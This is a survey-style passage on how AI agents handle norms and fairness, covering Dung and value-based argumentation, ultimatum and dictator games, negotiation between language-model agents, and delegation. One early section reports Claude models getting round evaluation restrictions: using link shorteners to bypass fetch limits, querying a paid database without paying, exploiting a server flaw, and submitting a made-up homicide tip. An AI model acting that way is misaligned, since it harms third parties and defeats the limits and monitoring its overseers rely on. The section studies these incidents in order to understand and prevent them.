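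Stating a rule can also make an agent too cautious. In one task, the agent had to ask somebody for directions while some of the people nearby were talking to each other. When Zhao and colleagues told the planners not to interrupt conversations, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent both complied and reached its goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. An agent can comply by speaking to nobody, so compliance alone is a poor measure of social skill.

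The small model that wrote hints for Gemini 3 Pro may be a step towards agents that identify norms by themselves. Given the scene and the goal, it identified the right norm 67.3% of the time. But it was trained on 1,100 images of the same eleven tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would identify an unfamiliar kind of norm.

### Working around a restriction

An agent that encounters a restriction may still treat it as an obstacle to get past. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For instance, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports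 that it also queried a state agency's database without paying the fee and exploited a software flaw on a university's server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It didn't publish the number of cases or what share of runs they made up, as Rijo points out, so the cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

In one case, an agent broke a norm that its instructions didn't mention. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form. Claude submitted a made-up sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page didn't describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging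 in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The tip went to spam and the police didn't investigate it.

Few people would need a rule against inventing evidence about a murder, but a planner that relies on a list of forbidden actions can take any action that isn't on it. Anthropic responded with a much broader limit, switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

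## How can an agent argue about norms and fairness?

A planner can settle a conflict between norms by weighting them, but the weights mean little to the person who loses out. If the woman in the clinic asks why a man went ahead of her, she would learn nothing from hearing that his norm weighs 40 and hers 5. She wants a reason, and she may have an objection to it, such as that his hand stopped bleeding ten minutes ago. A check-in program that stored its reasons as arguments could give her the reason and change its decision if her objection was good.

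### When an argument stands

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments in a dispute stand, using only a record of which ones attack which. Each argument is a point in a graph and each attack is an arrow. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if each of its attackers is attacked by an argument that stands.

The dispute in the clinic might contain three arguments:

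- A: The man should wait, because others came before him.
- B: He should go first, because he is bleeding.
- C: He has stopped bleeding.

B attacks A, because people treat bleeding as a valid reason to skip the queue, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the agent accepts C and rejects B. It then accepts A, because it has rejected A's only attacker. If a nurse adds that the wound has just reopened, the agent rejects C and accepts B, and the man goes first.

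Sometimes the arguments don't settle a dispute. Suppose the clinic robot meets a confused patient who needs directions, and the patient next to him is asleep. "Speak up, because he needs help" and "keep quiet, because she is asleep" attack each other. The robot can accept either argument if it rejects the other, so the graph has two consistent positions, which Dung called preferred extensions. A more cautious program could accept only unattacked arguments and the ones they defend (the grounded extension). Both arguments here are attacked, so that program would accept neither and give the robot no advice.

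### Ranking the values behind arguments

Value-based argumentation frameworks, which the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, can break such a tie. Each argument promotes a value, such as helpfulness or quiet, and an "audience" is a particular ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience only if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the value of the argument it attacks. If the clinic ranks helpfulness above quiet, the argument for keeping quiet can't defeat the argument for speaking, so the robot speaks. The same robot would keep quiet in a library that ranks quiet above helpfulness.

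Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* that a ranking of values leaves exactly one acceptable position, provided that arguments for the same value don't attack one another in a circle. When the robot must choose which of two confused patients to help first, the arguments for each patient appeal to the same value and attack each other, so a ranking can't settle the choice. They also separate disputes about facts from disputes about what to do. People share one world, so they should tend to agree on whether the patient is asleep, but they can reasonably rank values differently.

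A program can produce the arguments by filling in a template: in these circumstances, do this action to bring about new circumstances, which achieve a goal and promote a value. The goal is a state of affairs, such as having $20 more, and the value is the reason for wanting it. The template comes with standard questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would demote some other value, and whether a different action would do as well. An unfavourable answer becomes an attack on the argument.

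### An offer of 20

Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe an earlier model of the ultimatum game that works this way. It has six values: each player's money, each player's contentment, equality, and the proposer's generosity. A responder loses contentment by accepting a low offer, defined as less than 40% of the sum.

If the proposer offers 20 out of 100, the responder's argument for accepting is that 20 is better than nothing. Two arguments attack it: the proposer would end up with four times as much, and the responder would resent taking so little. The decision depends on how the responder ranks the three values behind these arguments.

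| Responder's ranking, highest first | Attack that succeeds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Own money, equality, contentment | None | Accepts |
| Equality, own money, contentment | The split is unequal | Rejects |
| Contentment, own money, equality | The offer is insulting | Rejects |

The rankings also lead to different predictions about other offers. A responder who puts contentment first accepts 45, while one who puts equality first rejects it because 45 and 55 aren't equal, and would even reject 60. Some responders among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea did turn down offers of more than half, as well as low ones. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion can't produce that result. It keeps the dislike of being ahead, β, below 1, so accepting 60 is always worth more than 60 − 20 = 40, while rejecting is worth nothing. But a wish not to owe the proposer a favour could also explain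 these refusals.

A plain ranking is too coarse in other ways. A responder who ranks equality above money rejects an offer of 49 as firmly as an offer of 1, and everyone who ranks contentment first has the same lowest acceptable offer, 40. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the lowest acceptable offer varies with how much the person minds getting less than the other player.

Arguments can represent intentions, which that formula leaves out. If the proposer could offer only 20 or 10, a designer could add the argument that 20 was the kinder choice. This argument attacks the claim that the offer is insulting, so a responder who cares more about contentment than money would have no reason left to refuse.

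### Giving money and taking it

In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse, so the model needs only the dictator's values. *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) models a dictator who can keep 100, 70, 50, 30 or nothing, and who may care about their own money, the other player's money, equality, the pleasure of giving, and not looking mean. More money is always better, but any gift provides the pleasure of giving.

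In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, dictators who care more about their own money than about the other player's make one of three choices. Those who rank their own money first keep all 100. Those who rank giving or their image above their own money, but their own money above equality, keep 70. The rest split the sum evenly. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, nearly all participants in experiments make one of these choices. Their model also accounts for people who give something less than half, whom Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't fit, but this is partly because 30 is the smallest gift the model allows. If any gift is enough to count as giving or to protect the dictator's image, a dictator who could give 1 should give 1, whereas in one experiment the most common gift was $3 out of $10.

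The model's more distinctive result concerns framing, or presenting the same choice in different ways. An experimenter can tell dictators to divide a sum that nobody owns yet, to give away some of their own money, or to take some of the other player's. The table shows what happens to four of the values when the dictator ends up with 70 and the other player with 30.

| Starting amounts (dictator, other) | Dictator's money | Other's money | Pleasure of giving | Equality |
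|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Promoted | Promoted | Promoted | Demoted |
| 100, 0 | Demoted | Promoted | Promoted | Promoted |
| 0, 100 | Promoted | Demoted | Unaffected | Promoted |

The economist Nicholas Bardsley found that people became less generous when they could take a partner's money. In the model, someone who takes money gets no pleasure from giving. Taking 70 also leaves the two players closer to equality than they were at the start, which gives the taker a respectable reason for a selfish choice. A utility function that looks only at outcomes assigns a 70/30 split the same value whatever the starting point, so it can't explain why people change their behaviour.

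Atkinson and Bench-Capon concede that a utility function that also depends on the starting point might explain the result. They still prefer arguments, partly because people are bad at putting numbers on what they care about, and partly because some risks are too great to take for a small benefit. Their explanation is hard to refute, because a dictator who has just received 100 to divide could see the starting point as 100 and 0 or as 0 and 0, and a modeller can choose whichever fits the result. They also suggest that framing may change the ranking of the values, which makes it even easier to fit the model to any result.

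### When the result depends on someone else

A proposer in the ultimatum game has to guess what the responder will do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticise the earlier model for assuming too much about the other player's values. In their newer method, an agent gives numerical weights to its own values and calculates what each action is worth at each probability that the other player will cooperate.

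They apply it to a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. They count gains and losses from 1, because a defector can always be sure of at least that much. For a player who cares half as much about the other's money as about their own, the outcomes are worth:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
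|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| Defect | 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 1 + 2p and defecting is worth 3.5p, so cooperating is better only if p is below about 0.67. A player who maximises this expected payoff cooperates with someone unreliable and takes advantage of someone reliable. If defecting against a cooperator also causes guilt that subtracts 1 point, defecting is worth only 2.5p, and cooperating is better whatever p is.

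An adviser can use this to argue, "With your values, you should cooperate whatever the other player does." The player can object that the adviser has overestimated how guilty they would feel, and the adviser can calculate how much lower the guilt would have to be to change the advice. But unlike the dictator model, this method requires someone to put numbers on values.

When Atkinson and Bench-Capon applied the method to the ultimatum game, agents that cared only about their own money made low offers, and agents that cared much more about generosity or the responder's contentment offered half. This roughly matches the differences between small-scale societies, where offers tend to be higher in societies whose members cooperate or trade more. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2018) reports that the model can reproduce the results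 of ethnographic experiments. The match is weak evidence for the model if researchers choose how much weight to give each value after seeing what people did. The earlier paper suggests a better test, in which researchers measure people's values with a questionnaire and then predict how they will play.

### Arguing for breaking a norm

Arguments from values can justify following a norm in one situation and breaking it in another, because they are based on the norm's purpose. British drivers keep to the left so that everyone can reach their destination without crashing. If a parked van blocks the left lane, a driver who obeys the rule has to stop behind it, which is safe but makes no progress.

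If a car is coming the other way, moving to the right endangers people in both cars, so the argument for stopping is stronger for a driver who ranks safety above progress. If the road is clear, moving to the right allows progress without reducing safety, so the values behind the rule support breaking it. The same values help the driver decide how to break it. Driving on the pavement would also get past the van, but it could endanger pedestrians, so crossing into the empty lane is better.

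An agent that uses value-based arguments doesn't need parked vans to be listed as an exception in advance. Once it has worked out the answer, it can store the exception and apply it to the next van without repeating the argument.

The method also justifies bad driving when the driver has bad priorities. For example, a driver who ranks progress above safety has a winning argument for pulling out in front of an oncoming car. Designers who let an agent break norms for good reasons therefore have to restrict which rankings it may use.

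### A council of stakeholders

A device in a home has to deal with several people and organisations that rank values differently. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a system that represents each of them by a set of norms written in advance. In one example, a smart house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Where the drug is illegal, the state's norms support telling the police, while the parents' norms support keeping the matter in the family. In a hospital, some patients may be allowed to smoke marijuana in certain areas. If the system detects ordinary smoke in the hospital and everyone's norms recommend sounding the fire alarm, it does so without further argument.

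Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *The Jiminy Advisor*, use a smart speaker that records a household and picks up signs of a serious danger to society. The manufacturer is registered in Norway. The law, the household and the manufacturer supply these norms:

| Source | Norm |
|---|---|
| Law | The device should comply with the law. |
| Law | A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law. |
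| Household | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. |
| Household | A device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it. |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects a possible critical danger should collect data without asking permission. |
| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

The household's own norms conflict because the speaker can't report what it heard without giving up some privacy. The manufacturer also wants to record without permission, which conflicts with both privacy and the GDPR.

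Jiminy tries to resolve such conflicts in three steps. It first puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, where some may defeat others. If that doesn't settle the matter, it combines their norms, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have made alone. For example, the law's norm about the GDPR applies only to companies doing business in Norway, and only the manufacturer's last norm establishes that this company does. Together, the two norms produce an argument against the manufacturer's own plan to record without permission.

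If more than one position remains, Jiminy uses rules about whose norms take priority in the situation. A designer might give priority to the law when lives are at stake and to the household otherwise. Liao and colleagues reject a fixed order in which the law always wins. They also reject majority voting, so a stakeholder gains nothing by repeating an argument. The speaker can explain its decision by naming the argument that defeated the household's.

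Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has limits. Several positions may remain equally justified, and stakeholders have to foresee the kinds of situation that will need a moral decision. The priority rules matter most in the hardest cases, so whoever writes them has a lot of power. The smart speaker example shows how the procedure works but doesn't test whether a real household would accept the result.

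### Training an agent with arguments

Alcaraz identifies further problems with using Jiminy to supervise a learning agent. Building the arguments takes a lot of computation, the procedure can't handle uncertainty about what an action will lead to, and the stored norms may reveal private information about stakeholders. The thesis proposes π-NoCCHIO, a system in which advisers based on Jiminy judge the agent's actions while it learns.

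If an adviser argues that the delivery robot is carrying an urgent blood sample, that argument defeats the norm against passing through the queue. The argument that nobody ordered the sample defeats this exception, so the norm applies again. An adviser with this second argument could catch a robot that abuses the exception, but only if somebody had anticipated the abuse.

An earlier system by Alcaraz and colleagues converted arguments directly into rewards. One way is to divide the number of surviving arguments in favour of an action by the total number of surviving arguments for and against it. Two in favour and one against give 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. The system then combined this score with the reward for the task, so a fast enough delivery could make up for a poor moral score. Alcaraz considers that acceptable for weighing moral values but not for norms that an agent is obliged to follow.

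π-NoCCHIO therefore builds on Neufeld's learning agent, which estimates the reward and the number of norm violations separately for each action. That agent discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit, then picks the one with the highest reward from the rest. If every action exceeds the limit, it considers only those with the fewest expected violations.

Alcaraz also proposes an algorithm that extracts exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour, so that designers don't have to write them all by hand. But the records may contain exceptions that nobody should copy. If a receptionist regularly lets her friends go first, the algorithm could learn that friendship is a reason to skip the queue.

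The thesis tests these parts separately. Alcaraz compares two versions of the agent on a simulated taxi task, in which the agent has to learn its job while following norms. He tests the algorithm that extracts exceptions on standard datasets and compares its accuracy with that of a common machine-learning method. The methods against norm avoidance are tested in small artificial decision problems. Good results on each part wouldn't establish that the whole system works, because a mistake in the extracted exceptions would also corrupt the judgements the agent learns from.

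### Who supplies the arguments and the ranking

In Dung's graphs, an argument is accepted if no other argument attacks it, however bad it is. The result therefore depends heavily on who writes the arguments and which values they include. In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper plays all summer while an ant stores food, and in winter the grasshopper begs for some. If the only values are life and pleasure, the ant can refuse only by ranking its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life. If somebody adds justice and ranks it above the grasshopper's life, the ant has a principled reason to refuse. If somebody then adds mercy and ranks it above justice, the ant should share.

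A defender can reply that a utility function depends just as much on its designer's choices, and that those choices are easier to see in an argument. The ant's critics can object to the ranking of justice above life much more easily than to a weight of 0.7. Designers can also take rankings from outside sources, such as court decisions, instead of inventing them.

Language models could reduce the work of writing the arguments. In Zhu and Lazar's tests, leading models covered most of the philosophers' points, so a model could probably suggest many arguments that a designer would miss, including some for situations nobody foresaw. But if nothing challenges the model's arguments, the graph will be one-sided, and models also tend to side with their users. A designer could have one model propose arguments and another use the standard questions to attack them. Since different models often make the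 same mistakes about norms, the people affected should also be able to add their own attacks.

### Whether the reasons drive the behaviour

Atkinson and Bench-Capon present their model as an account of how participants reason, but the participants' choices alone can't establish that. A person may reject an offer of 20 out of anger and mention equality only when asked, so a ranking that predicts the refusal doesn't show that the person weighed arguments. Many different rankings also predict the same choice.

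How a machine's reasons relate to its behaviour depends on how engineers build it. If a program may act only on the arguments that stand, those arguments are the reason for what it does. An agent trained in the way Alcaraz proposes instead acts on the estimates of reward and violations that it learned from the advisers' judgements. The arguments can explain why the advisers counted an action as a violation, but the agent may have learned inaccurate estimates from those judgements.

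The link between explanation and decision is weakest when a language model produces both, since it can choose an action for one reason and write down another. Engineers could have the model supply only the arguments and let a separate program work out which ones hold up against the others and choose the action. The decision would then follow from the stated arguments, although the model could still influence it by leaving some out. To check for this, a tester could remove the argument that supposedly decided the case and see whether the action changes.

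## What happens to fairness when agents negotiate?

An agent that bargains for someone needs the other party to agree. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. As in the ultimatum game, even a selfish agent has to avoid offers that the other side will reject as unfair, but a supplier who feels cheated can also retaliate or stop dealing with the user. Suppose an agent buys paper for an office each month and saves $20 compared with the next-best supplier. One month, it notices that the supplier is short of cash and negotiates another $60 off. If the supplier then refuses to sell to the office again, the lost savings will exceed that $60 after four months.

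Albin (1992), in *Fairness Issues in Negotiation*, similarly argues that human negotiators have to moderate their claims, if only to avoid constant stalemates and keep the other side from pursuing its aims elsewhere. Druckman and Wagner cite a study in which people playing lawyers for homeowners and contractors reached better agreements when they regarded the process as fair. Reaching a better agreement may also have made the process seem fairer.

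A selfish negotiator has reason to be fair only if others learn how it behaves. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) describes mathematical models of the ultimatum game in which players copy whoever earns more. If nobody knows which offers a responder has accepted before, offers fall towards zero, because rejecting a low offer costs the responder money and builds no reputation. Offers become fairer when players know this history. Cimpeanu and Stewart then added artificial agents that rewarded fair play. Depending on the starting conditions, the simulated people became fair to everyone, to nobody, or only to the artificial agents.

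In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, De Melo and Terada (2019) found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, though the gap was smaller when the machine had a virtual face with a familiar ethnicity or a friendly expression. In the experiments on the "machine penalty", the gap disappeared when language-model agents acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

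### Four kinds of fairness

Albin distinguishes four kinds of fairness in negotiation.

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Who takes part, with what resources and under what conditions | People living near a planned waste site have a seat in the talks |
| Process | How the parties treat each other during the talks | A seller doesn't hide that a "Persian" rug is a copy |
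| Procedural | The method for reaching a result | One child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece |
| Outcome | Who ends up with what | Workers divide joint earnings by hours worked |

In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) use these categories to design a program that helps a person negotiate.

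A fair procedure can favour whoever knows more. Suppose one child cuts a cake that is half chocolate and half lemon, and another chooses a piece. The cutter values the chocolate half at 2 and the lemon half at 8, while the chooser values them at 6 and 4. A cutter who knows this can put all the lemon and just under a sixth of the chocolate in one piece. The chooser values that piece at slightly less than 5, so she takes the other. The cutter gets about 8.3 out of 10 by his own valuation, while the chooser gets about 5 by hers. An agent that can guess well what the other side wants would have the same advantage.

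### When one side has a better model

In its office marketplace, Anthropic tested how much such an advantage is worth. Besides the run whose deals employees carried out, it held two simulated runs in which each of the 69 employees was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all the runs, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. An item would cost about $5 more if the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku than if they swapped models, a large difference given that the average price was about $20.

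The same buyer and seller traded the same broken bicycle for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. In the all-Opus run, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. Albin notes that people commonly accept splitting the difference as fair, but it rewards an inflated opening price. If the seller's agent had suggested $95, the midpoint would have been $75. Opening prices may explain some of Opus's advantage. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, whereas Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35.

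The employees didn't seem to notice the disadvantage, even though they saw the results of every run. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance.

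People who don't know that they got a worse deal have no reason to reject it or go elsewhere, so the selfish argument for fairness fails here. The evidence comes from one company's employees trading inexpensive belongings, and Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus also found better trading opportunities. Still, the evidence suggests that asking users whether their deals were fair is a poor way to detect this kind of inequality.

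### How language models play bargaining games

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In the dictator game, it also gave away more than people do. Teo concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium than people.

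In the ultimatum game, however, fairness conflicts with the standard equilibrium, in which a selfish player makes a minimal offer. One of the fifteen studies, by Kitadai and colleagues (2024), found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to this equilibrium than to the results of experiments with people.

According to Teo, models reproduce textbook solutions from their training data, while people depart from those solutions because they can't do all the calculations. This explanation fits the result for stronger reasoners but not GPT-3.5's generosity, since the textbook solution to the dictator game is to keep everything. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) suggests that training models to be agreeable may also make them concede too readily. If so, a model's offer would depend on whether its reasoning or its agreeableness had more influence.

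The review is weak evidence about current models. Teo took the sizes of the differences from abstracts where possible, but most abstracts didn't give them. Two of the studies in the table had no human comparison, and many used models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The finding that stronger reasoning leads to more selfish play comes from a single study of the ultimatum game, so it shows only that this can happen.

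Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether fixed rules improve negotiations between agents, using two models and 30 trials per condition. When the agents bargained freely, they reached agreement in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other. A set order of offers and replies raised both figures to 100%, a gain of only one or two agreements per model. They also ran auctions designed so that bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy. One model did this in every trial, while the other usually bid close to its valuation but matched it exactly in only one trial of 30.

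### Cooperation that depends on the prompt

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two games over repeated rounds. In the first, the agents bid for network capacity. Each pays its bid and receives capacity in proportion to it. If two agents each value the full capacity at 2, the selfish equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the capacity, worth 1, and gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but gain 0.9.

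The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When told to maximise their gain in the current round only, they settled at the selfish equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over all rounds, they changed their actions very slowly. A third prompt explained that everyone would gain by lowering their bids together, and told the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. With this prompt, they reached nearly the best joint result. The agents were largely carrying out a strategy they had been given, though Yao and colleagues describe the result as a tendency to cooperate.

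In the second game, agents buy a good whose unit price equals the total quantity bought. If two agents value each unit at 15, each buys 5 units in the selfish equilibrium and gains 5 × (15 − 10) = 25. If both buy 3.75, each gains 3.75 × (15 − 7.5) = 28.1. The agents reached this cooperative result by the fifth round. When the researchers made one of them buy more, the other retaliated, then forgave it after a concession. Cooperation broke down as the final round approached because the agents would soon have no future rounds in which to benefit from it.

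Cooperation also broke down when the agents' valuations differed enough. They still bought similar quantities when the difference was small, but suddenly switched to selfish play once it was large. Yao and colleagues don't report the difference at which this happened, but they explain the switch by the fact that agents lose more points by matching each other as the difference grows. If the other agent buys 3.75 units, an agent that values the good at 15 loses about 3.5 points by buying the same amount instead of the quantity that is best for itself. An agent that values the good at 21 loses about 24. Buying equal quantities is a poor standard of fairness in such cases anyway, because one agent has much more use for the good.

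Even successful cooperation between the buyers may be unfair to the seller. In the equal game, the seller's revenue falls from 10 × 10 = 100 to 7.5 × 7.5 ≈ 56, although it keeps a quarter of the goods. The buyers together gain only about 6 points. This is a problem of structural fairness because the seller has no agent in the game. In a real market, the buyers' cooperation might count as collusion.

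These experiments use self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself. Self-play can show whether a model can coordinate with a partner that reasons the same way, and how prompts affect this, but not how the model would do against a person, a different model or an opponent trained to exploit it. Yao and colleagues found that their agents assumed the other side's payoff was the same as their own. That assumption is correct for a copy with the same valuation but will often be wrong in a market.

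### What people expect of an agent that acts for someone

Fair behaviour by an agent also depends on what people expect from it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways of splitting £10 in the dictator game. Half were told that the dictator was a person, and the rest that it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

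The even split received the highest average rating in both cases, but on a scale from −1 to 1 it scored about 0.2 lower when a language model made it. The gap was about the same for an offer of £4, and there was no clear gap for offers of £8 or more. An agent that divides money evenly may therefore get less credit than its user would for the same decision. One possible reason is that people suspect the user of delegating the decision to avoid blame. Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier work on people using machines to deflect blame for unfavourable offers.

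In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they found it more acceptable to reject a language model's offer than a person's, but the difference was statistically significant only for offers of 6 to 10 out of 10. Those offers were generous, so anger at low offers from machines can't explain the difference. Perhaps refusing a generous offer seems less rude when a machine makes it.

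Participants rated rejections by a language model about the same as rejections by a person, and Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't oppose machines enforcing fairness. People may still object mildly, because participants rated rejecting an offer of nothing about 0.1 lower when a language model did it, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants were also judging other people's games, and might feel differently if an agent's refusal cost them money.

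### What people do through agents

Delegation can change what people choose as well as what others expect. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more than people who faced the same decisions while driving. They argue that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about the wider consequences. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also reports more prosocial choices under delegation, in a game where a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a likely loss.

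*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) found that people cheated more when a machine reported results for them. The participants did tasks such as reporting die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. They cheated most when they could give the machine a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, instead of telling it what to report.

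Both results can hold because delegation can affect people in more than one way. Deciding in advance distances people from the temptation of the moment, which can make them fairer. But giving an agent a vague goal also distances them from the wrongful act, so they can more easily benefit from dishonesty they didn't ask for. The tasks differ too, since cooperation in a social dilemma helps the other players, while an honest report of a die roll has no obvious beneficiary.

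The same person might therefore choose an even split when an agent asks how to divide a sum, yet tell it to "get me the best price" without asking how it did so. In Anthropic's marketplace, one user at least chose the tactic himself, telling his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". An agent that asks its user to approve specific tactics beforehand would probably keep the benefit of deciding early and make it harder for the user to remain conveniently ignorant, though none of these studies tested this in a negotiation.

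### When two fair agents can't agree

Negotiations can fail even if both agents try to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that follow different principles for choosing among deals that benefit both sides. For example, two companies' agents may follow different principles and choose different delivery plans, even though neither company gets anything unless the plans match.

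| Plan | First company | Second company | Total | Worse-off company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

An agent that maximises total welfare chooses A, and an agent that follows maximin chooses B. Both choices are defensible, but because the agents disagree, both companies end up with 0. Maximising the Nash product leads to a third choice, a coin toss between the plans. The product is 4 for either plan, but the coin toss gives average gains of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5. The principles disagree because the companies' positions are unequal. If the plans were mirror images, such as (3, 2) and (2, 3), any principle that treats the companies impartially would accept a coin toss.

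Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually did. In unequal bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same fairness principle and sharply between agents with different ones. In a coin-collecting game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

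The proposed remedy is a "norm-adaptive" agent, which has a list of acceptable principles instead of one. It starts with one and watches its partner. If the partner is following another principle on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no principle on the list. If two agents both accept total welfare and maximin and pick again with equal chances after each mismatch, they have an even chance of matching in each round, so they mismatch once on average before they agree. In the experiments with the delivery plans' payoffs, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no principle in common.

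Flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. The table shows the average payoffs to the first and second company, ignoring any rounds lost before the agents agree.

| | Second agent accepts both principles | Second agent accepts only maximin |
|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts both principles | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent accepts only total welfare | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does best when its own agent is stubborn and the other company's is flexible, but if both agents are stubborn, neither company gets anything. The method therefore replaces the original bargaining problem with another, over how flexible the agents should be. It also assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs and that designers can list the acceptable principles in advance.

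Language-model agents could instead discuss which principle to use. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of agents debate for three rounds about how to allocate scarce hospital resources. One agent followed an ethical framework, while the other had no framework or was biased towards certain demographic groups. Their final allocation sometimes met fairness standards that neither agent would have met alone. This suggests that argument can correct some bias, but the paired agents didn't hold different, equally defensible principles.

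Discussion also lets a selfish agent present its interests as principles. Albin observes that when several norms seem to apply, each party often chooses the one that favours it. In the delivery example, total welfare favours the first company and maximin favours the second, so each agent's behaviour would look the same whether or not it was sincere. A flexible agent could learn more by checking whether its partner keeps to the same principle in a later deal where that principle works against the partner.

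## How should norms and fairness enter advice and decision support?

Many programs make recommendations and leave the decision to a person, rather than bargaining or acting on anyone's behalf. A program that advises a group has to combine views that people can state for themselves. If three flatmates ask it how to split the money from their cellar, each of them can object to its suggestion. A program that advises one person has to allow for others who aren't there to give their side. When a man asks a chatbot whether he owes his sister an apology, she can't correct his account of the missed dinner.

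### Building an allocation rule with the people it affects

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, matches surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers. Allocation rules such as maximin don't specify how many extra minutes volunteers should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

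Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people involved set this balance. Over a year, staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors built 23 models of their own priorities. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and chose which one should get a donation. A program estimated from these choices how much weight the person gave to each factor. Fifteen people also wrote a scoring rule by hand and saw where it disagreed with the model learned from their choices. Ten of them picked the learned model as the one that represented them better.

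The models then vote on every donation. If there are m possible recipients, each model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and so on down to 0, a method called the Borda rule. Nearly all the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose that everyone within a group agrees and that three organisations could take a donation:

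| Group (votes) | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
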